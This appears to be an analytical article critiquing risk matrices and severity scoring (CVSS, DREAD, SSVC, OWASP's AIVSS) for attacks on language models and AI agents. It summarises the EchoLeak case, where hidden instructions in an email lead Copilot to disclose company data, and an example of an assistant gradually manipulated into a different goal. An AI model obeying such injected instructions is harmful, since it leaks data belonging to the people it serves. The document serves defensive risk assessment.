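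Consistent colouring means equal risks get equal ratings. No grid can fully achieve this, because risks with the same product of likelihood and impact lie on a curve and cells have straight edges. Cox therefore applies the condition only to the top and bottom categories.

These conditions rule out many grids. For example, a High cell can't share an edge with a Low cell. Suppose two such cells meet at an impact of 0.5, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A risk with an impact of 0.49 and a probability of 0.95 is rated Low, even though its product of 0.47 is larger than the 0.28 of a High risk with an impact of 0.51 and a probability of 0.55.

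There can't be a High cell in the bottom row or left column either, since each of those cells includes risks close to zero. Cox's full theorem goes further and requires the whole bottom row and left column to be Low. No 2 by 2 grid meets all the conditions. With three risk levels and evenly divided scales, only one 3 by 3 grid does:

| | Impact 0 to 0.33 | Impact 0.33 to 0.67 | Impact 0.67 to 1 |
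|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.67 to 1** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Probability 0.33 to 0.67** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Probability 0 to 0.33** | Low | Low | Low |

Only one 4 by 4 grid is valid, and it has four High cells in the top right corner. Krisper reports two valid 5 by 5 grids. Many published matrices break the rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found inconsistent colours in most of the oil-industry papers they examined, according to JPT. The OWASP Risk Rating grid also breaks the rules, because it rates a risk with low impact and high likelihood as Medium.

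But few security teams would want to use the valid 3 by 3 grid, because it rates both a 30 percent chance of the worst possible loss and a 5 percent chance of a trivial loss as Low. The conditions prevent a High risk from being smaller than a Low one, but they don't prevent range compression or improve resolution much. If the risks are spread evenly, even the valid 4 by 4 grid guarantees the correct order for only about 22 percent of pairs.

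### Arbitrary scales and ambiguous words

A team also has to decide whether a higher grade number means more or less risk, and where to divide the grades. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied 30 papers that recommended matrices as a best practice. Higher numbers meant greater risk in 25 of them and lower risk in the other five.

Reversing the direction of the scale reverses the order of the bank's two risks, though the direction shouldn't matter. If 1 is the worst grade and 5 the mildest, A has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1, for a score of 4. B has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, for a score of 6. The lowest score is now the most urgent, so A comes first.

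Thomas and his colleagues also changed the category widths and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. If the bank moved the top of likelihood grade 3 from just below 50 percent to just above it, B's score would drop from 12 to 9. A, with a score of 10, would then rank above B, although neither risk had changed.

They measured the distortion with a "lie factor", which compares the differences shown in a graphic with the differences in the data. It is unclear how widespread the distortion is. In a talk reported in Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold said that about 1,300 papers all had a lie factor above one on at least one axis. But according to JPT, none of the 30 papers in the published study gave enough figures to calculate the lie factor.

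Written definitions can leave gaps too. Krisper notes that in the car standard's examples, one exposure grade covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers those that occur "once a month or more often". A situation that occurs eight times a year doesn't clearly fit either grade. The choice of grade can change a part's safety level, and moving a borderline part from the strictest level to the next one down can halve the development effort.

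Many matrices label likelihood with words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which people read very differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The official guidelines define "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. The researchers divided the overlap between each person's range and the official one by the whole span that the two ranges covered.

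The average overlap was 32 percent for people who saw only the words. A link to a table of definitions raised it to 39 percent, partly because fewer than half of those people opened the table. The overlap rose to 66 percent when the numbers appeared in brackets after the words. The participants were members of the public, and security staff may do better, but a company that defines its grades in an appendix probably can't rely on people to look there.

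Assessors also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by the decision researcher Douglas Hubbard, in which 75 percent of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If likelihood and impact scores each followed this pattern independently, over half of all risks would land in four of the 25 cells.

Some assessors may choose a grade because of the risk rating it produces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the matrix may bias their estimates, consciously or not. An engineer who knows that a 4 will make a risk High and delay a product launch has a reason to choose a 3.

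### Likelihood depends on the defences

Even precise probabilities can mislead when there is an attacker, because an attacker, unlike a storm, may choose a target whose defences are weak. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, raised this objection to a formula used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, so their product is the likelihood.

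Because of the threat shifting that NIST describes, reducing one risk can make the likelihood estimate for another out of date. Suppose a company estimates a 40 percent chance of a leak through injected emails this year and a 5 percent chance of a leak through shared documents. If an email filter cuts the first figure to 4 percent, the second is no longer valid, because it assumed that attackers could still use email.

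The ranking itself can affect what attackers do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who sees the defenders' ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker skips the two ranked most likely, because the defenders may be prepared for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may be too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two ranked most likely never happen.

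Another attacker might be unsure which attack will work and try the one the defenders rank as most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then correctly predict which attack is tried. A company's own risk register is usually private, but anyone can read the OWASP LLM Top 10 and guess which problems many companies will fix first.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attack in one of two ways. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded without any defences in place. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The expected number of lives saved depends on what the attacker can find out beforehand:

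| Defence | Attacker can't investigate and chooses B | Attacker can first find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Light against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

In the right-hand column, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of learning that B will work and using it. The light defence then saves 800,000 lives, which contributes 480,000 to the average. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and this adds 96,000. The defender's initial estimates are the same in both columns, but the better defence is different.

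Cox suggests that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that gives the best result after that response. To do this, they need to know what the attacker wants and what the attacker can find out. This analysis is probably unnecessary for criminals who send the same injection to a million addresses, since they hardly react to what one company does. A fixed likelihood is much less reliable for a determined attacker with a single target, who can adapt to its defences. Replacing the matrix with expected losses wouldn't solve this problem, because a calculation in dollars and percentages still relies on a fixed likelihood.

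Defences can overlap too. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list until the money runs out may not give the best set of fixes when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, two prompt injection filters built on the same model will often miss the same attacks. They could rank first and second on a company's list, but the company might be safer with one filter and a limit on what its assistant can send.

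### What matrices can do well

Critics disagree about what to do with risk matrices. Krisper would replace them with probability distributions. Cox advises using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind each one. Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations, especially when the users are inexperienced or biased, but finds them very effective for presenting data and getting quick results in a workshop.

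A workshop can reveal hidden assumptions. If an engineer gives data poisoning a likelihood of 2 and a colleague gives it a 4, they may discover that only one of them knew the company trains on customer feedback. Vatanpour and colleagues also value these discussions and recommend that matrices "inform, but not drive" decisions. Cox's results don't count against this use, because a discussion can be useful even if the final order is wrong.

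There isn't much evidence that matrices improve decisions, though. Cox found little rigorous research on the question, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing an improvement. The case for workshops is based mostly on practitioners' experience.

Clear definitions deal with some of the other objections. Talbot complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper doesn't describe likelihood levels. In a comment on Eight to Late's post, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight programme that defines five levels in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system. An AI company could similarly define impact by the number of customer records exposed. Such definitions would reduce disagreements over what the words mean, but they wouldn't prevent the reversal in Cox's 2 by 2 example, because every risk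 there already has an exact probability and impact.

Logarithmic scales limit how badly a score can misorder two risks. Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) proposes a logarithmic matrix to reduce some of the known limitations. Suppose each likelihood or impact grade covers a tenfold range and the team adds the two grades. Each cell then covers at most a hundredfold range of expected loss. If two totals differ by one, the risks may still be in the wrong order, but their expected losses then differ by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is right.

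On such a scale, the bank might start likelihood grade 5 at 10 percent and impact grade 1 at $100,000. A would get 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and B would get 5 and 1. Adding the grades gives A 8 and B 6, so A ranks first. This works only if the top impact grade has an upper limit. If it covers every loss above $20 million, range compression returns for the losses that matter most.

People often misread logarithmic scales, but better labels can help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total in the UK. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix were not significantly better at comparing flood risks than people who read a short text. In the second, each grade stood for five times as much as the one before, and the researchers labelled the grades either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25,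 125, 625. The average score on 18 comparison questions was 7.6 with the first labels and 10.4 with the second.

The labels seem to have mattered more than the grid. People who read a text with the second set of labels and a separate key scored 10.9 on average, slightly more than those who saw the same information in a standard matrix. The experiment tested whether people understood the stated risks, not whether the estimates were right.

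These results show that a team can avoid many of the large reversals by choosing better scales, although any grid loses some detail. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, concludes that the problems with matrices are inherent in their structure and can't be overcome, a common criticism that therefore looks too strong. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a drinking-water programme in Alberta that assigns numbers to frequency and consequence and uses their product to place each risk in the matrix. They think this probably avoids results that are worse than random, provided the numbers are valid.

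A well-built matrix can also separate the highest risks from the lowest. A team could act on the High risks at once, leave the Low ones for later, and improve its estimates for the risks in between. It should still check the Low group for rare but ruinous losses, which can fall there under Cox's conditions.

A workshop might help with an attacker who adapts, which better scales and definitions don't. Someone can play the attacker and say what they would try after each proposed fix, and the team can then grade those attacks again as if the fix were in place.

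## Do existing scores tell AI attacks apart?

Even a well-built scale is of little use if every attack gets about the same score. In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan reported roughly this result for attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks from the research literature with DREAD, CVSS version 3.1, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, a decision tree that gives an action instead of a number. They concluded that existing methods are inadequate for such attacks because the scores varied so little.

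The attacks fall into seven classes, with eight attacks in each. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every factor of every attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and rounded the result. They also read the systems' explanations and questioned any that looked mistaken. They used AI because they thought human experts might need months or even years to do the ratings.

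Their published scores cover these ranges:

| Attack class | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC: attacks in the most urgent category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 5.8–7.8 | 6.9–8.5 | 1.9–3.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 6.6–7.8 | 5.4–8.2 | 3.0–3.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 6.2–8.0 | 5.9–9.3 | 1.9–4.4 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 6.2–7.6 | 5.9–7.5 | 2.0–3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 6.2–8.0 | 6.8–8.6 | 3.4–3.8 | 8 of 8 |
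| Membership inference | 5.6–8.0 | 6.8–8.6 | 3.1–4.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5.8–7.8 | 5.3–9.3 | 3.7–4.9 | 7 of 8 |

The researchers measured the spread of each DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating factor with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For example, the damage scores for the eight black-box jailbreaks were six 8s and two 9s, with a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the coefficient is about 5 percent. The coefficient for damage was below 10 percent in five of the seven classes and highest for evasion, at 13.45 percent.

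CVSS and SSVC use named options, so the researchers used entropy to measure how much the ratings varied within each class of eight attacks. Entropy is 0 if all eight get the same option and 1 if they split evenly between two. Many CVSS metrics had an entropy at or near 0. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks.

The eight extraction attacks each scored either 6.8 or 8.6 on CVSS. Their ratings differ only in attack complexity, which the raters judged High for five attacks and Low for three. SSVC put all eight in its most urgent category, "Immediate", along with 39 of the other 48 attacks. With 47 of 56 attacks in that category, SSVC gives very little help to a team that can fix only one problem this week.

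### Where the scores do differ

The poisoning attacks are harder to fit into this account, since their CVSS scores run from 5.3 to 9.3. Best-of-Venom, which plants false examples in the preference data used to train a model, scored lowest. The raters considered it complex and thought the attacker would need local access and some privileges. BackdoorLLM scored highest, and they rated it as simple, remote and open to anyone. However, BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for studying backdoors, so it is unclear which attack they were scoring. Prompt injection scores have nearly as wide a range, from 5.9 to 9.3.

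OWASP Risk Rating also separates some classes quite well. Every poisoning attack scored higher than every evasion attack and every white-box jailbreak. Most of the gap between poisoning and evasion comes from impact, because the raters thought poisoning could expose confidential data and evasion mostly couldn't.

However, the researchers changed the method by multiplying likelihood by impact, using scores up to 10 and leaving out loss of accountability. They also defined skill level as the expertise an attack needs, which makes difficult attacks look more likely.

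Measuring spread within each class can also hide how useful a metric is. All eight extraction attacks have a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, while all eight evasion attacks have the reverse. Both metrics therefore have zero entropy within each class, yet either one distinguishes extraction attacks from evasion attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan acknowledge that these metrics vary between classes but still count their uniformity within a class as a limitation.

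### What a narrow spread can't show

Similar attacks may simply deserve similar scores. The extraction attacks in the study all pull text out of a model, mostly memorised training data such as names and phone numbers, and none copies the model itself. The evasion attacks include flipping letters, adding typing errors and swapping words for synonyms, all to fool a text classifier. The harm to the classifier's owner may be nearly the same each time.

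The choice of attacks probably narrowed the range of scores too. The attacks came from research papers, and researchers seldom write about attacks that barely work. A sample that included failed and trivial attacks might have produced many lower scores.

Spread isn't evidence of accuracy either. A team could rate every factor at random and get plenty of variation, but the resulting ranking would be worthless. To check whether a score is accurate, researchers would have to compare it with something outside the scoring system, such as how often each attack succeeds or how much damage it does. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest including success rates in future methods, but didn't use them to check the existing scores.

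The averages support part of their complaint. Once one arithmetic error is corrected, every attack class averages between 6.8 and 7.2 under DREAD. Membership inference ties for the lowest average under DREAD but has the highest under CVSS, 8.15. A company choosing between defences against these classes would get a different answer from each method, and the DREAD answer would depend on differences of a few tenths of a point.

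### Three raters with different habits

The individual ratings show another possible cause of the narrow spread. These are the CVSS scores for the eight white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker has full access to the model:

| Rater | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Perplexity AI | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Published result | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 |

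GPT-4o's average is two points above Perplexity's, while the published scores for the eight attacks differ by at most 1.6 points, so the score depended more on the rater than on the attack. The three raters gave the ReNeLLM jailbreak scores of 9.3, 7.4 and 5.9, each in a different severity band. Llama rated seven of the eight attacks identically on every metric. CVSS offers several values for each metric, so at least some of this uniformity came from the rater.

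Averaging also produced ratings that none of the three raters had given. For all eight attacks, GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality as High and the other two rated it as None. The researchers recorded the average as Low, although they describe averaging as a way to align scores with the majority. The rating options form an ordinal scale, for which Stevens would have allowed a median. The median here is None, and using it would lower the first three attacks from 7.5 (High) to 6.8 (Medium).

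The human review created a different problem because it affected how much the scores varied, which is how the study judges scoring methods. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP scores, the reviewers asked it for objective and distinct evaluations, and it then changed three of the factors by a point each. The request may also have corrected a superficial answer.

Before scoring the attacks, the researchers tested their procedure on nine ordinary software flaws that already had official ratings. The averaged CVSS ratings matched the official ones on every metric for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC ratings did so for only one. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so their official CVSS ratings may have been in the systems' training data.

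### How well language models score flaws

Larger studies have since tested language models on rating ordinary software flaws. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had six models rate more than 31,000 CVEs from their descriptions. They left out the CVE numbers so that the models couldn't just recall the published answers.

GPT-5 did best overall, with 89 percent of its ratings correct for user interaction and 72 percent for privileges required. On attack complexity it got 84.7 percent right, but a rater who always answered "Low" would have got 83.9 percent. GPT-4o got 81.9 percent, slightly worse than always answering "Low". This is a problem for the 56-attack study, because attack complexity is the only metric that separates its extraction attacks.

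The models also tended to make mistakes on the same CVEs, so combining their answers improved the results only slightly. Averaging three raters helps when their errors are independent, but if all three misread a description in the same way, the average will be wrong too.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, found that models' severity ratings were biased, but not towards the middle of the scale, as the narrow spread might suggest. They gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a site where researchers report flaws for a reward. Vendors and researchers had already agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity band for 49.6 percent of the reports, compared with 39.2 percent for always answering "Medium".

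With every prompt, the language models scored at least 45 percent of the reports too high. When the prompt included one example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. A simpler statistical method based on word frequencies tended to give Medium scores instead.

Feng and colleagues suggest that models overrate severity because they need only one plausible way to do serious harm to justify a high score. Justifying a low score takes evidence that nothing worse can happen, which reports rarely contain. Many reports also describe what a flaw "could lead to", and models tend to treat this as something the researcher has shown. Researchers who publish new attacks on AI have a similar incentive to stress the worst outcome, so the same bias may have raised the scores in the 56-attack study, where the lowest published DREAD score is 5.6.

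Models are also unreliable at calculating the final score. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model without extra training gave a value for each metric and a total score, but the total followed from those values for only 3.4 percent of the CVEs. Feng and colleagues saw the same fault in much larger models and recommend using ordinary software to calculate the score from the model's values, which removes these errors.

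The 56-attack study contains several errors of this kind:

- Four attacks have DREAD ratings of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5, which average 7.0. Three of them have that total, but the fourth, a method for detecting copyrighted books in training data, has 6.4. The error moves it from High to Medium.
- Two black-box jailbreaks have a CVSS score of 7.2, although their ratings give 5.8. A third has 5.4 and should have 3.7, which is Low. Either the ratings or the totals are wrong.
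- The largest spread reported for any DREAD factor is 21 percent, for the reproducibility of prompt injection. The eight scores behind it give about 15 percent.

The wrong CVSS totals don't affect the study's entropy figures, which depend only on the ratings. But if those ratings are right, the correct scores for black-box jailbreaks run from 3.7 to 8.2, a wider range than the published one.

### Do people agree with each other?

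Human experts aren't a firm standard for judging the models. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. Each rated four of eight ordinary software vulnerabilities with version 3.1.

Participants had the most trouble with Scope, the metric for damage beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60 percent chose Unchanged and 40 percent chose Changed, and the statistical measure of agreement was close to zero. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants also disagreed about the attack vector of a Chrome browser flaw, with about 70 percent choosing network and the rest local.

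Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again. Of these people, 68 percent gave a different severity band from the one they had given before. The figure sounds worse than it is, because changing either of the two ratings was enough to count. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 had changed, or about 43 percent:

| Problem | People | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
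|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a browser cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the changes, 24 were decreases and 27 were increases. People in this survey were inconsistent without leaning much in either direction, unlike the language models that Feng and colleagues tested. This difference matters because averaging can cancel out random errors but not a shared tendency to score too high.

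Wunder and colleagues chose problems and metrics that experts had told them were difficult, so people may agree more about typical flaws. Two of the four repeated problems were missing precautions that do no harm by themselves, and some participants doubted that CVSS should apply to them. The researchers also summarise an earlier study of CVSS version 2 by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants rated flaws mostly chosen at random and 38 percent of ratings fell in a different severity band from the official one.

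In Wunder's survey, people who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate than the others, but those who consulted its documentation while scoring did better. About 30 percent had never read the documentation. Most participants knew that scores differ between raters, but three quarters still found CVSS useful.

Version 4.0 no longer has the Scope metric, which should remove some of the disagreement. But assessors still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends, as with the email assistant and its mailbox.

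### Two official scores for EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the attack can work even if nobody opens it. According to a description quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the email sits in the inbox until an employee asks Copilot a routine question. Copilot may then retrieve the email while looking for an answer, and the instructions can make it disclose information to the attacker.

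Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, which is Critical, as recorded in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The NVD gave it 7.5, which is High. The two agree on six of the eight base metrics, including a High loss of confidentiality. They differ on Scope and integrity:

| Scope | Loss of integrity | Score | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Critical) | Microsoft |
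| Changed | None | 8.6 (High) | – |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 (High) | – |
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (High) | NVD |

Changing either of Microsoft's two choices, on scope or on integrity, would take the flaw out of the Critical band. Wunder's participants barely agreed on scope, and the integrity question is the same one that came up with the email assistant. A company that fixes Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month could therefore have a different deadline depending on whose score it used.

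This much disagreement isn't unusual for the two organisations. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) reports 82.2 percent agreement between them, apparently counted metric by metric, compared with 75 percent for EchoLeak.

Microsoft's published rating also includes temporal metrics, which record that an official fix exists and that no exploit code was known. Applying them lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1, so the flaw scores as Critical only if the temporal metrics are left out.

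SSVC ratings can change quickly too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the rating as "total" by 14 June. The other two ratings, that nobody was exploiting the flaw and that attackers could automate attacks on it, stayed the same.

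Microsoft and the NVD both rated user interaction as None, which may be wrong, because the attack doesn't work until an employee asks Copilot a question. CVSS guidance counts a similar attack, using a malicious script stored on a website, as requiring user interaction because the victim has to visit the page. If the same reasoning applies to EchoLeak, Microsoft's base score falls to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5, which is Medium.

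## Does OWASP's scoring system for AI agents do better?

No CVSS base metric records whether an AI system acts alone or waits for a person's approval. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fill this gap for AI agents. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

OWASP explains the idea with SQL injection, an old kind of flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. In OWASP's example, the flaw has a CVSS score of 8.0 (High) in a passive reporting tool. If an agent can read the same database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, the flaw can do far more damage, and OWASP wants it rated Critical.

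The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

### Ten factors and a formula

Assessors first score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores, so neither of the official scores for EchoLeak can be used in the formula. Assessors then rate the agent on ten factors, scoring each one 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present.

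The table applies the factors to two agents. One comes from OWASP's example of goal manipulation, in which an attacker gradually talks a long-running online assistant into pursuing a different goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The other is the email assistant from the earlier examples, and its scores are one reasonable set.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | OWASP's online assistant | Email assistant |
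|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on broad information about them | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies a lot, with weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
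| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can tell why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 1 | 0 |
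| **Factor sum** | | | **6.5** | **5.0** |

The score takes two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Assessors use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless they have evidence for other values.

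In the goal-manipulation example, the flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct losses are small. The gap to 10 is 7.9, so the uplift for the agent is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. Adding this to 2.1 gives a final score of about 7.1. The flaw's rating rises from Low under CVSS to High, and the uplift makes up more than two thirds of the final score.

This result depends on a doubtful factor score. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the attacker's conversation changes its goal. But under OWASP's scoring guide, an agent that can update only its own prompts or settings should get 0.5, and this assistant has no tools it could alter. With 0.5, the factor sum is 6.0 and the final score is 6.7, which is Medium.

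The email assistant's score rises much less. Its CVSS score of 8.7 is 1.3 below the maximum of 10, so the uplift is about 0.63. The resulting AIVSS score of 9.3 moves it from High to Critical.

### Why almost every flaw scores high

Suppose an agent has a factor sum of 8 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift then closes 77.6 percent of the gap, and without mitigation the formula simplifies to:

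AIVSS score = 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS

Every flaw in this agent scores between 7.8 and 10. Flaws with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more are rated Critical, and the rest are rated High. Even a harmless bug, with a CVSS score of 0, would get 7.8.

This is range compression again, as in a risk matrix, and it shows in the ten worked examples that OWASP provides, one for each of its main risks to agents:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
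|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
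| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. Seven of the examples have factor sums of 7.5 or more, which guarantees a rating of at least High whatever the CVSS score.

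Serious risks to agents may belong near the top of the scale, and OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks. But a company with several capable agents would have trouble using the scores to decide what to fix first, because nearly everything it found would be High or Critical.

The uplift might be worth this loss of detail if it put the flaws in a better order. In these examples it hardly changes the order, although OWASP warns users that it can "significantly reshuffle the rank order". Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, the two examples tied at 9.4 separate, and a new tie appears at 9.7. The rest of the CVSS order is unchanged.

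Evidence of real attacks also affects scores unevenly, because the threat multiplier applies only to the uplift. Raising the multiplier from 0.50 to 1.00 increases the goal-manipulation score from 4.7 to 7.2, but the tool-misuse score only from 9.7 to 9.9. The difference between a published exploit and a real attack changes a score by at most 0.3 points. MITRE treats the same distinction in ATLAS as a sign of likelihood.

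OWASP explains the small difference by saying that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and need no special preparation. It adds that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. These reasons show that an attack would be easy, but not that anyone has a motive to carry it out.

### Counting the same danger twice

Some of the uplift repeats information already in the CVSS score. CVSS 4.0 has separate metrics for harm to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to consider everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. Assessors then score tools and multi-agent interaction again as factors in the uplift.

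The tool-misuse example counts the agent's connections twice. The agent is connected to internal development systems, so the CVSS metrics for harm to other systems are all High. The same connections help give it a 1 for both tools and multi-agent interaction. The effect is small here because the CVSS score is already 9.4. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0, those two factors would add about 1.2 points.

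The factors also sometimes describe the attacker's agent rather than the one that needs protecting. In the identity-impersonation example, a criminal uses an AI system to impersonate somebody and extort a chief executive. The points for autonomy, tools and changing identity are for the criminal's system. The victim's company can't restrict that system's permissions, so it can't use a high factor sum to decide which of its own agents to change.

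### What strong defences do to the score

Strong mitigation multiplies the result by 0.67, so the highest possible score is 6.7, which is Medium. A system with strong mitigation can therefore never be rated High, however much harm an attack could do. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical.

In one of the examples, an agent runs a city's water treatment plant. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to the agent, which then shuts off the water supply. The score is 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1 with strong mitigation. A modest data leak might fall in the same band as the lower score, although a successful attack on the plant would still leave the city without water.

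A lower score for a well-defended plant is reasonable, because good defences make an attack less likely to succeed. But the formula gives every defence that qualifies as strong the same one-third reduction, whether it blocks 95 percent of attacks or 99.999 percent.

The multiplier also keeps scores from falling very far. For an agent with a factor sum of 8 and a published exploit, every possible flaw scores between 5.2 and 6.7 under strong mitigation. All ten of OWASP's examples become Medium if the defences are strong, so the scores give a team with well-defended agents almost no help in ranking the remaining flaws.

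OWASP justifies the 0.67 multiplier by arguing that agents behave too unpredictably for any defence to remove all the risk they add. But the multiplier applies to the whole score, including the CVSS part. With strong mitigation, the supply-chain example drops from 9.7 to 6.5, below its CVSS score of 9.3, even though OWASP elsewhere describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor".

OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and says its designers chose it by consensus. It plans to adjust the figure as companies report how well their defences work. Raising it even slightly, to 0.70, would allow a maximum score of 7.0 and make High ratings possible again.

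### A warning that the formula ignores

In a section on the statistical limits of AIVSS, OWASP cautions that the scores are ordinal, so a step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not mean the same as a step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

This is good advice, but the formula doesn't follow it. The CVSS score is ordinal, yet the formula subtracts it from 10 and multiplies the difference. It also adds up the factor scores, which are ordinal too. Adding them assumes, for instance, that going from no memory to long-term memory adds exactly as much danger as going from constant human approval to full autonomy.

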